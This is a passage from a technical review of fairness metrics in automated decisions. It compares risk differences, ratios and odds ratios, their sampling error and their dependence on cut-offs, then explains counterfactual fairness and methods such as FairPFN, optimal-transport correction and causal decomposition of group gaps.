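The dependence on cut-offs can also make a correction look better than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. One model had predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter, and the tool brought this ratio to 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Part of this increase may come from the tool's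 aim of maximising a different kind of accuracy. If the lender refused everyone predicted to default, poor borrowers would be far worse off than before, despite near-perfect parity.

### Pooling departments

The odds ratio has its own problem when an auditor combines several sets of decisions. Suppose a firm has two departments, and each gets 100 applicants from each group.

| | d₁ | d₂ | RD | RR | RC | OR |
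|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department X | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Department Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Both together | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.54 | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is 4 in each department but 3.45 in the firm as a whole. Both groups split evenly between the departments, so there is no confounding by department, although a change like this usually suggests that the groups applied to the departments in different proportions. If three quarters of group 1 had applied to the stricter department Y and three quarters of group 2 to X, for example, the firm's RD would be 0.45, although it is 0.3 in each department.

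This happens because the firm's denial rates are the averages of the departments' rates, but its odds of denial are not the averages of their odds. The firm's RD is therefore the average of the departments' RDs, and its RR and RC are weighted averages of theirs, so they must fall between the departments' values. Group 1's odds, for example, average 2.5 across the departments (1 in X and 4 in Y), but are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, in the whole firm. Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*.

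This matters because auditors often adjust for department using *logistic regression*, a statistical model that gives its results as odds ratios. An auditor who ran it first without the department and then with it would see the odds ratio rise from 3.45 to 4, and might conclude that the firm's overall figures had understated discrimination. RD wouldn't give that impression. For the same reason, an odds ratio from one department isn't directly comparable with one from the whole firm.

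### Ratio or difference?

Yeh and colleagues, who recommend ratios, also worked out how much the choice matters. The ratio gap is the difference divided by the larger rate. If both rates lie between a and b and differ by D, the larger one is at least a + D and at most b, so the ratio gap lies between

D/b and D/(a + D).

When rates are between 0.4 and 0.7, a difference of 0.05 means a ratio gap between 0.07 and 0.11, so either measure is adequate. When rates are between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference could mean a ratio gap from 0.12 to 0.83.

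To see what real data would produce, they drew the parameters of a simple classifier at random 1.5 million times for each setting. They used two data sets, COMPAS and LIAR. COMPAS contains American records for predicting reoffending, and the groups were black and white defendants. LIAR contains political statements for detecting lies, and the groups were Democrats and Republicans. They compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates.

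Accuracy mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the difference and the ratio gap rose and fell almost together. Error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with very different ratio gaps. When the classifiers couldn't use race or party, their error rates never differed much, but the ratio gap still ranged from 0 to 1. A model that doesn't use the protected attribute may therefore meet a limit on the difference without any changes.

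The results for trained models were more mixed. When Yeh and colleagues added the gap to the loss as a penalty, it mattered little whether they measured it as a difference or a ratio. They then tried an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, that the gap stays within a limit. In one COMPAS setting, the ratio gap varied widely among models with a limit on the difference, but not among those with a limit on the ratio. They prefer the ratio as the safer choice and advise anyone who uses the difference to report both.

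The recommendation is harder to apply to selection rates, on which it wasn't tested. Researchers who study errors normally compare error rates, so the choice of ratio is obvious. Selection decisions give two ratios, one of selection rates and one of denial rates, and the recommendation doesn't specify which to use. The lenient lender has a ratio gap of 0.5 in denial rates but only 0.01 in selection rates, so it would pass a limit of 0.1 only if the limit applied to selection rates.

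*No-Free-Fairness* (June 2026) has the same difficulty. It argues for a ratio partly because a ratio matches both the selection-rate comparisons in American employment rules and relative risk in epidemiology. But the employment rules compare rates of a good outcome (RC), while epidemiologists usually compare rates of a bad one (RR), so these precedents support different ratios.

Its best argument is that a falling RD can hide a widening inequity. Suppose a lender cuts its denial rate from 20% to 12% in group 1 and from 10% to 4% in group 2. RD then falls from 0.10 to 0.08, while RR rises from 2 to 3. Yet the lender now refuses 8 fewer people per 100 in group 1 and 6 fewer in group 2, so group 1 has gained more. No theorem can settle whether the gap has widened, because the answer depends on whether one cares about relative burdens or the number of people affected.

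The main argument for using differences is that they reflect how many people are affected. Denial rates of 0.15% for group 1 and 0.1% for group 2 have the same RR as rates of 45% and 30%, but group 1 has 5 extra denials per 10,000 applicants in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

The other argument is that ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. *No-Free-Fairness* concedes that trivial fluctuations can dominate the ratio when both rates are tiny, so it divides by a floor, c, whenever the denominator is below c. With a floor of 5%, the lenient lender's RR of 2 becomes 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, which no longer compares the groups. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) instead discards any scenario in which the ratio of selection rates exceeds 5, on the grounds that such values may be unrealistic.

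Žliobaitė came to the opposite conclusion from Yeh and colleagues and advised against ratios altogether. In her simulations, ratios could show severe discrimination when there was almost none, especially if few people got the favourable decision. She also objected that ratios are asymmetric. Swapping the groups turns an RC of 0.5 into 2, which is twice as far from 1, though taking logarithms would fix this.

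But plain differences did badly too. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants and the lender approves 90% of them all, RD is only 0.11 even when every refusal goes to group 1, the worst possible case for that group. So she prefers the normalised difference, which divides RD by its largest possible value and would be 1 here. However, the setup of her simulations favours this measure. She created discrimination by ranking group 2 ahead of group 1 in a chosen share of the data, and the normalised difference recovers that share almost by definition.

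People who want a ratio have long disagreed about which one to use. In 1958, the statistician Mindel Sheps asked whether doctors should count the living or the dead. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) explains that the answer depends on what the treatment does. If a vaccine prevents polio in some people and causes it in nobody, the relative fall in polio cases is the share of people who would otherwise have had polio but are protected by the vaccine. The relative rise in people without polio doesn't correspond to a share of any group. If an exposure only does harm, as with smoking, the meaningful figure is the relative fall in survival.

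Being in a disadvantaged group is more like smoking. In the first employer's causal model, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 would have passed as members of group 2, and 200 of those 500 failed, which is 40%, or 1 − RC. This reading supports RC over RR, but it assumes that group membership never helps anyone, and the selection records aren't enough to establish that. Under the alternative equations, where a change of group turns weak candidates into strong ones, RC is still 0.6, but all 500 applicants who would have passed as members of group 2 fail as members of group 1.

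No single measure is right for every purpose. RD seems best for counting the people affected, and RC has a useful causal meaning if the assumptions hold. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* suggests looking at both relative risks and discussing the matter further if they conflict. The simplest precaution is to publish the two selection rates, from which readers can calculate all four measures.

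### Sampling error

Even the right measure is only an estimate. The ratios need a different interval from RD, because they can't go below zero but have no upper limit. The usual method works with the logarithm and converts back at the end. For RR it is

ln RR ± z × √(s₁/(n₁d₁) + s₂/(n₂d₂)),

and swapping each s and d gives the version for RC. For OR, the expression under the root is the sum of 1 divided by each of the four counts in the table. For the first employer, with selection rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the 95% intervals are:

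| Measure | Estimate | 1,000 per group | 30 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD | 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.24 | −0.04 to 0.44 |
| RR | 1.4 | 1.30 to 1.51 | 0.91 to 2.15 |
| RC | 0.6 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.31 to 1.15 |
| OR | 2.33 | 1.94 to 2.80 | 0.81 to 6.73 |

With 30 applicants per group, every interval includes both parity and very large gaps. An auditor who reported only that the result was "not significant" would leave out that the gap could be very large. Žliobaitė points out that significance tests don't measure the size of a gap, and that failing to find discrimination may only mean the sample was too small.

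Measuring rare outcomes takes far more data. In the *FairLens* results, the ratio of 9 for InternVL3 comes from six healthcare questions about 171 Asian and 353 Black faces. The adverse rate for Asian faces was 0.1% of about 1,000 answers, which is a single answer. With one more adverse answer for an Asian face, the ratio would have been about 4.6, and with one fewer, it would have been undefined. The formula above gives an interval from roughly 1.2 to 69, which is still too narrow because the formula treats six answers about the same face as independent. Khazaie and colleagues list the lack of confidence intervals among their study's limitations.

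Checking RR against RC doesn't help much, because both come from the same sample. In a simulation by Thomas and Hettmansperger, the two estimates had a correlation of −0.87. A sample that happens to make RR too high will therefore usually make RC too low, and both will exaggerate the gap.

Small groups distort the results most when software reports the gap between the highest and lowest rates, because extreme rates are most likely in groups with few people. Narla's COMPAS test data had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. In a group of seven, changing one person's result shifts the rate by 14 percentage points. The Fairlearn tool seemed to widen one model's gap from 0.55 to 0.71 when all groups were included, but it narrowed the gap from 0.39 to 0.19 when only groups of at least 30 people were counted.

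Leaving out small groups gives a steadier number, but then nobody checks how the system treats them. An auditor can instead report each group's rate with its own uncertainty interval, which will be very wide for a group of seven people.

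## What does counterfactual fairness require of a predictor?

The formal definition of counterfactual fairness starts from one person's record. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for anyone with recorded features X = x and protected attribute A = a,

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take.

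### Reading the definition

- *X = x, A = a*, after the bar, is what we know about the person. It is identical on both sides because both sides concern the same actual person.
- *U* stands for the person's background variables, which nothing in the model causes.
- *Ŷₐ(U)* is the prediction that results from setting A to a and running the structural equations with this person's U. On the left, that is the actual prediction. On the right, A has the value a′, and everything that A affects changes with it.
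- *P* means that the whole distribution of possible predictions must match, not only the average.

Suppose a test score follows the equation

score = 60 + 10A + U,

where A is 0 or 1, as in most of this literature, and 0 is the disadvantaged group. Someone with A = 0 has scored 65. Abduction gives U = 65 − 60 = 5, action sets A to 1, and prediction gives a score of 60 + 10 + 5 = 75.

A predictor that repeats the score gives 65 in the actual world and 75 in the counterfactual one, so it is not counterfactually fair. A predictor that uses only U, such as 65 + U, gives 70 in both.

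Because the equation compares probabilities, it can hold even when changing A would change the decision for an individual. Suppose a record fits two values of U equally well. Under one value, the employer would select the person only if A = 0, and under the other, only if A = 1. The probability of selection is then one half on both sides of the equation, although changing A would reverse the decision under either value of U. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a unit-level version of the criterion, which fixes U, from a population-level version. The two versions coincide if the record determines U exactly, as the proofs in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assume.

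Kusner and colleagues considered requiring the two predictions to be identical with probability 1. They kept the looser wording partly because a predictor that draws at random separately in each world could fail the stricter test even if A did not affect anyone's odds.

### Which inputs are safe

A *descendant* of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps:

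1. Let W be a non-descendant of A. No chain of arrows leads from A to W, so A plays no part in producing W's value.
2. Abduction starts from the same record on both sides of the definition, so it gives the same distribution for U.
3. Setting A to a or to a′ changes only A and its descendants. For any given U, W therefore has the same value in both worlds.
4. W then has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any prediction calculated from W. The same argument covers several non-descendants at once.

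The background variables U have no causes in the model, so a predictor can always use them without violating counterfactual fairness. The converse of the theorem is false, because a predictor can use descendants of A and still be counterfactually fair if their effects cancel out.

The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a predictor that gives everyone the same number satisfies it. Even a perfect predictor can fail. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to know who will default. If prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, some of those people will default because they have no job. A lender that could foresee every default would still be treating them differently because of their group. Kusner and colleagues want such a lender to predict from whatever A did not cause, even if its predictions are less accurate.

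The theorem also permits some odd inputs. A child's race does not affect the mother's race, so the mother's race is a non-descendant of the child's race, and a predictor could use it freely. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of protected attributes should also include the mother's race.

### The red car

The obvious way to avoid discrimination by race is to leave race out of the inputs. Kusner and colleagues call this *fairness through unawareness* and use a car insurer to show how it can go wrong. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The causal graph is

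A → X ← U → Y,

where X is the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate. To put invented numbers on it, let X = 2A + U and Y = 3U, with two groups of equal size and a variance of 1 for U.

An insurer that ignores race and fits a straight line to X gets a slope of Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 3/2 = 1.5. Belonging to group A = 1 raises a person's X by 2, so it raises their predicted accident rate by 3, although it has no effect on their accidents. If the insurer includes race, the same regression gives

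Ŷ = 3X − 6A = 3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U.

The term −6A removes exactly what race added to X, so the insurer has to use race to predict fairly. The method that ignores race introduces an unfairness that wasn't in the accident data.

Including race works here only because race has no effect on accidents. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Segregation makes neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. If the outcome were Y = 3U + X, where X is neighbourhood and U is an unobserved factor, a regression on X and race (A) would reproduce it exactly, including the part of X that comes from race. To be counterfactually fair, the city would have to predict from an estimate of U, without using X.

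### Building a fair predictor

A developer who is willing to assume more can use more information in the predictor. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption, which are unrelated to Pearl's three levels of causal questions.

| Level | What the developer assumes | What the predictor uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which recorded variables A affects | Recorded non-descendants of A |
| 2 | Unrecorded causes, such as knowledge, that influence the records with some randomness | The likely values of those causes, given the record |
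| 3 | Exact equations, such as a function of the recorded causes plus an error term | The error terms, found by subtraction |

Level 1 needs the fewest assumptions, but race and sex can affect almost everything in a person's file, so there may be nothing left to use. The score equation above is an example of Level 3, which extracts the most information.

Their learning algorithm, FairLearning, takes the causal model as given:

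1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from the distribution that the causal model implies for their record.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each value of U.
3. Train an ordinary model, such as a regression or a neural network, to predict Y from U and the recorded non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, find the distribution of U from their record and average the model's predictions over it.

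The finished predictor still needs to know each person's race or sex, because steps 1 and 4 use it to infer U.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA), race and sex. They believed that race and sex influenced every score, which ruled out a Level 1 predictor.

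For Level 2 they assumed that an unrecorded variable, the student's knowledge, affects all three scores and is independent of race and sex. For Level 3 they predicted LSAT and GPA from race and sex and kept the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A student whose LSAT was 3 points above the prediction for their race and sex has an LSAT residual of 3. They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

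| Predictor | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

The root mean squared error was 6.4% and 5.2% higher for the two fair predictors than for the predictor that used all the variables, and 2.4% higher for the one that left out race and sex.

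They then checked whether the full and unaware predictors were counterfactually fair. They assumed that their Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data and used it to generate students with a different race or sex. The full predictor's results shifted when race changed, and the unaware predictor's shifted somewhat less. Neither shifted much with sex, because sex had almost no effect on the scores in the fitted model.

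This test shows how the two standard predictors would behave if the knowledge model were right. It can't show that the model is right, and the Level 2 predictor was certain to count as fair under that model. Kusner and colleagues expected this criticism and answered that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold. That is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it wouldn't reassure a law school that its own predictions were fair. Robertson and colleagues later used a different graph for the same survey, with extra arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades, because the scores come in that order.

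A second example depends even more on the choice of unrecorded variable. Kusner and colleagues used data on 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, and modelled arrests, searches and use of force as effects of race and a hidden trait. They labelled this trait "criminality" and assumed it was independent of race, but did not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

### Flipping the attribute

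A simpler test, like the court's in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, is to change only A in a person's record and see whether the prediction changes. This needs no causal model, but it doesn't measure counterfactual fairness.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, measured from 0 to 1. Income equals 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. With the same U, he would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant. Changing only his nationality in the data produces an immigrant who still earns 0.9. If the fraud model uses only income, that change cannot affect its output, even if the model assigns a high fraud risk to an income of 0.7.

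In the red-car case, flipping A while holding X fixed gives the wrong answer for both predictors. The unfair formula, 1.5X, passes because it doesn't contain A. The fair formula, 3X − 6A, fails because its output changes by 6.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, use flips to correct a model. Their method runs a trained classifier f twice, once with each value of A, and averages the results:

f̂(x) = ½(f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)).

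They state that their use of "counterfactual" is purely operational and involves no causal model. The average removes the classifier's direct use of A but not A's influence through other features. Averaging the insurer's fair formula in this way would give 3X − 3, which changes by 6 when a person's race changes and X responds, twice as much as the formula that ignored race from the start.

On the Adult census data, averaging cut the gap between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). Accuracy changed by less than half a point for either model. Arévalo and Oliva proved that the gap disappears if the other features are independent of A. This assumption, which they call mild, rules out the indirect effects that distinguish counterfactual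 fairness from merely flipping A.

The paper also states that half the average effect of flipping A is an upper bound on the remaining gap in error rates between groups. This can't be true in general, because flipping A has no effect on a model that ignores A, yet the model's error rates can still differ between groups because their other features differ.

A flip can still help an auditor answer the narrower question of whether the scoring system's own use of proxies for protected attributes changed a decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that neutralises those proxies in an application and measures how the score changes. The auditor only needs to be able to run the system.

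Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compare flipping the protected attribute alone with a method that also includes its indirect effects. They ask a language model what a person's record would have looked like if the protected attribute had been different. They instruct the model to change only features with a plausible causal link to the attribute and to avoid stereotypes. The analyst doesn't have to write down a causal model, but the results then depend on the causal assumptions the language model learned in training, which are harder to inspect than a graph.

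### Equal averages

One could also require that A have no effect on average, so that the employer would select the same share of people if everyone belonged to group 1 as if everyone belonged to group 2:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 2)).

Kusner and colleagues object that requiring only a zero average effect would allow strong discrimination against half the population if there were equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half. Suppose an employer selects everyone who scores at least 70, and U is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. The score is U for members of group 1 and 100 − U for members of group 2, so the employer selects people with U of 70 or more in group 1 and 30 or less in group 2. The selection rate is 30% in both groups and the average effect is zero, but no one who is selected would still be selected if they belonged to the other group.

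Comparing two people with the same record can hide an effect of group membership, and it can also suggest one that isn't there. With the score equation 60 + 10A + U, if two people both scored 75, the first with A = 0 and the second with A = 1, their values of U are 15 and 5. The fair predictor 65 + U gives them 80 and 70. Each of them would have got the same prediction in the other group, even though the gap looks like discrimination against the second person.

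### Measuring how far a predictor falls short

The definition gives only a yes or no, and few real predictors would pass exactly. Zhou and colleagues measure the violation by the *total effect*, the average absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions:

TE = E|Ŷₐ − Ŷₐ′|.

This measure is 10 for the predictor that repeats the score and 0 for the predictor 65 + U. It uses absolute values, so gains and losses can't cancel out.

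For yes-or-no decisions, Valério and colleagues use two *switch rates* that Carreiro and colleagues proposed in 2023. The *positive switch rate* (PSR) is the share of people with a negative result who would have had a positive one in the counterfactual world. The *negative switch rate* (NSR) is the share of people with a positive result who would have had a negative one. The example of the employer with a pass mark of 70 shows how these rates differ from the risk difference (RD). Group 1 has 1,000 applicants, each with a score of U, and 300 of them pass. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 applicants if they were in group 2, under different equations.

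| Score in group 2 | RD | PSR for group 1 | NSR for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U + 20 | 0.2 | 200/700 = 0.29 | 0/300 = 0 |
| 120 − U | 0.2 | 500/700 = 0.71 | 300/300 = 1 |
| 100 − U | 0 | 300/700 = 0.43 | 300/300 = 1 |

The first two rows have the same RD but very different switch rates. In the last row, the RD is zero, although changing group would reverse the result for 600 of the 1,000 applicants.

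Switch rates share a weakness with parity measures because both depend on the cut-off. If membership of group 2 adds 20 points to everyone's score, only people within 20 points of the pass mark can switch. An employer that moved the pass mark to where few people score would have fewer switches, but the total effect on scores would still be 20 points.

Valério and colleagues applied switch rates to the COMPAS records. They trained three standard classifiers without race as an input. A positive result here is unfavourable, because it predicts that the defendant will reoffend. To get counterfactuals, they used an algorithm to search for causal graphs that fit the data, assuming that nothing else in the data causes race, age or sex.

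| Classifier | White defendants, if Black: PSR | Black defendants, if white: NSR |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Under these causal models, between a quarter and two fifths of the white defendants whom a classifier predicted would not reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. The estimates hardly varied between graphs, and the 95% interval for the random forest's PSR was 0.417 to 0.423. But this interval reflects only uncertainty about which graph is correct. It considers only graphs without hidden common causes, and every model used linear equations.

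### Averaging over counterfactuals

Recent methods try to lose less accuracy or to manage with less causal knowledge. Zhou and colleagues keep an ordinary predictor and average its output over the two worlds:

fair prediction = P(A = a) × prediction for the actual record + P(A = a′) × prediction for the counterfactual record.

This resembles Arévalo and Oliva's formula, but here the other features change along with A. If the predictor repeats the score and the two groups are the same size, the person with A = 0 and a score of 65 gets the average of 65 and 75, which is 70. With A = 1 they would have scored 75, and the average would still be 70.

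Zhou and colleagues proved that no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this average if A is independent of U, the record determines U and the original predictor is the best possible. Under these assumptions, the average equals the best prediction from U alone, so in theory it has no advantage over Kusner and colleagues' approach. Its practical advantage is that a developer can apply it to an existing model.

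They also worked out the minimum cost of fairness. For squared error, it is

p(1 − p) × the average over U of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²,

where p is the share of people with A = 1. If Y is the score itself, the cost is 0.25 × 10² = 25, which means that even the best fair predictor misses by 5 points. In the red-car example the cost is zero, because drivers with the same U have the same accident rate in both groups.

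Errors in the counterfactuals carry over to the predictions. If an analyst thinks that A adds 7 points to the score when it really adds 10, the person with a score of 65 gets the average of 65 and 72, or 68.5. With A = 1, the same person would get the average of 75 and 68, or 71.5. The prediction still depends on A, by the 3 points that the analyst missed. Zhou and colleagues proved a general bound on the total effect, which is at most the largest error in the counterfactuals multiplied by how steeply the predictor responds to its inputs.

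*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) combines the actual and counterfactual features before training instead of combining predictions afterwards. In the example, the person would enter the training data with a score of 70 whichever group they belonged to. Any model trained on these features is counterfactually fair, so the developer can train it without a fairness constraint.

### FairPFN

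FairPFN, the system that Robertson and colleagues built, needs no causal model from the user. It is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, and it learned from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each one, the training procedure:

1. generated a random causal model in which a two-valued protected attribute has no causes
2. drew a data set from it, including outcomes that the attribute had influenced
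3. cut every arrow leaving the attribute and generated the outcomes again
4. trained the network to predict the second set of outcomes from the first data set

A user then supplies a real data set and says which column is the protected attribute, and FairPFN makes its predictions without further training.

Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 artificial data sets for which they knew the true counterfactuals. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, even though some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01 on a probability scale, and its accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. The largest difference between any individual's actual and counterfactual predictions was under 0.05 on the law school data. For Adult, the paper reports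 this difference as 0.2 in one place and 0.75 in another, so it is unclear how much predictions changed for the worst-affected people.

The real-data results again relied on causal graphs that the researchers assumed. FairPFN also depends on causal assumptions, because data alone usually can't determine which causal model is right. It in effect averages over the explanations that fit the data, giving more weight to those that were more common in its artificial training data. If discrimination works differently in the real world than in the artificial models behind that training data, users can't tell from the output.

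It also handles only one protected attribute, which must have two values and not be caused by any other variable in the data. Outside these conditions it behaves like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, it removed the effect of race, but its predictions depended more on sex than an unconstrained model's did. Its results varied more on small data sets, mainly those with fewer than 250 records.

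### Regression by optimal transport

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) corrects the output of an existing model that predicts a number, such as a grade. It assumes that an unrecorded ability, V, is independent of the protected attribute and that the analyst can recover V from the record. Chance events, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, also affect the record, and the counterfactual uses a new random draw of them. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness requires that among people with the same V, predictions have the same distribution in every group.

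The correction averages the two groups' predictions at each rank. Suppose a student's predicted grade is higher than that of 80% of the students in her group with the same ability. At that rank, the prediction is 3.0 in her group and 3.4 in the other. If the groups are the same size, she and a student at the same rank in the other group both get the average, 3.2. *Optimal transport* is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible, and it guarantees that this correction changes the predictions no more than necessary.

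Because few students have exactly the same ability, the method groups them into intervals of V. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, and narrow ones contain too few students to estimate the distributions. Generali Lince and colleagues proved that with the best width, the remaining unfairness shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of people. Halving this bound takes about eight times as much data. They also proved that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate.

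If full fairness reduces accuracy too much, developers can mix the original and corrected predictions. In theory, with perfect estimates, an equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full correction would add.

On the law school data, they compared their method with a predictor that uses only V and with one that enforces statistical parity overall. The figures are relative, so an unfairness of 0.009 means that 0.9% of the original model's unfairness remained.

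| How V was estimated | Method | Error | Counterfactual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner-style causal model | V only | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| | Optimal transport | 1.054 | 0.009 |
| Neural network (autoencoder) | V only | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| | Optimal transport | 1.002 | 0.2 |

With the causal model, optimal transport removed 99% of the measured unfairness and increased error by 5%. With the neural network's estimate of ability, it removed only 80%, and enforcing overall parity made the unfairness more than 16 times worse. Only the estimate of the students' ability differed between the two sets of results. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that if the estimated ability still contains information about race, bias can persist even when the distributions match perfectly.

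## How much of a gap between groups is caused by the protected attribute?

Two groups can have very different selection rates even if nobody treats them differently. Suppose the first employer was filling two roles, and applicants chose which one to apply for:

| | Applied for role X | Selected | Applied for role Y | Selected | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 140 (70%) | 300 (30%) |
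| Group 2 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 420 (70%) | 500 (50%) |

Within each role, the employer selects the same share of both groups. Group 1 does worse overall because most of its members apply for role X, which is harder to get. The risk difference (RD) is 0.2, the same as it would be if the employer had a single role and marked down everyone in group 1.

### Simpson's paradox and conditional parity

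In *Simpson's paradox*, an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within each of its parts. Here it disappears, but it would reverse if the employer selected 25% of group 1's applicants for role X and 75% for role Y. Group 1 would then have the higher selection rate in both roles but the lower rate overall, at 35% against 50%. This can happen because a group's overall rate is an average of its rates in the two roles, weighted by the share of its members who apply for each.

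*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal selection rates among people who share some further characteristic M, such as the role they applied for:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, M = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, M = m) for every value m.

The employer meets this condition but fails ordinary parity. Which result matters more depends on why the groups apply for different roles, and the table doesn't show why.

### Three parts of the gap

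Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, distinguish three kinds of route that can connect the protected attribute (A) to a decision:

- *Direct:* A → Ŷ. A recruiter sees the applicant's group and marks them down for it.
- *Indirect:* A → M → Ŷ. Group membership affects a *mediator*, such as role choice, and the mediator affects the decision.
- *Spurious:* A ← C → Ŷ. A common cause, such as the region a family comes from, affects both.

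*Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that the spurious part isn't an effect of A, because it arises before A. It can still be a form of discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of redlining, where a bank refuses service to certain districts whose racial make-up differs from that of the rest of the city.

To measure the three parts, they compare the two actual selection rates with two hypothetical ones, here called q and r:

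| Rate | Meaning | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Group 1's actual rate | 0.3 |
| q | Group 1's rate if the employer treated them as members of group 2, but they made the same role choices | 0.3 |
| r | Group 1's rate if they had been members of group 2, with whatever role choices would have followed | 0.5 |
| s₂ | Group 2's actual rate | 0.5 |

The risk difference is then

RD = (q − s₁) + (r − q) + (s₂ − r),

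where the brackets hold the direct, indirect and spurious parts in that order. The equation always holds, since q and r cancel out. Zhang and Bareinboim call it the *causal explanation formula*. Their version has minus signs because it measures some of the parts in the opposite direction.

For the employer, q is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3. If group membership causes the difference in role choices, r is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. The whole gap of 0.2 is then indirect, and the direct and spurious parts are both 0. But if the difference in role choices comes from a common cause such as region, as in the earlier example of confounding, r stays at 0.3 and the whole gap is spurious.

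Ratios can be split too, by multiplying instead of adding, as Shingaki and Kuroki (2024), in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, show. In the terms used here,

s₂/s₁ = (q/s₁) × (r/q) × (s₂/r),

which for the employer is 1 × 1.67 × 1.

The split isn't always unique. Suppose the employer selected only 50% of group 1's applicants for role Y, and everything else stayed the same. Group 1's rate would fall to 0.26, and the gap would be 0.24. Changing the treatment first and the role choices second gives a direct part of 0.04 and an indirect part of 0.20. Changing the role choices first gives 0.12 for each. The results differ because the unfair treatment occurs only in role Y, so it lowers group 1's rate more when more of the group applies there. Plečko and Bareinboim average the two orders, which here gives 0.08 and 0.16. The order doesn't matter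 in a linear model without interactions, where the direct part is the coefficient of A in a regression that includes the mediators and common causes.

### What the split assumes

Nobody observes q or r. If the analyst has recorded the mediators (M) and common causes (C), Zhang and Bareinboim estimate them as

q = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, m, c) × P(m | A = 1, c) × P(c | A = 1)

r = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, m, c) × P(m | A = 2, c) × P(c | A = 1),

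where each sum runs over all values m and c. The three factors describe how the employer decides, what values the mediators take, and what background people come from. Using A = 1 in all three gives s₁, and using A = 2 in all three gives s₂. The calculation therefore goes from one group's rate to the other's by switching one factor at a time.

The assumptions differ between the parts:

- The spurious part requires that no unrecorded common cause link A to the decision. The same assumption gives the *total effect*, which is the direct and indirect parts together.
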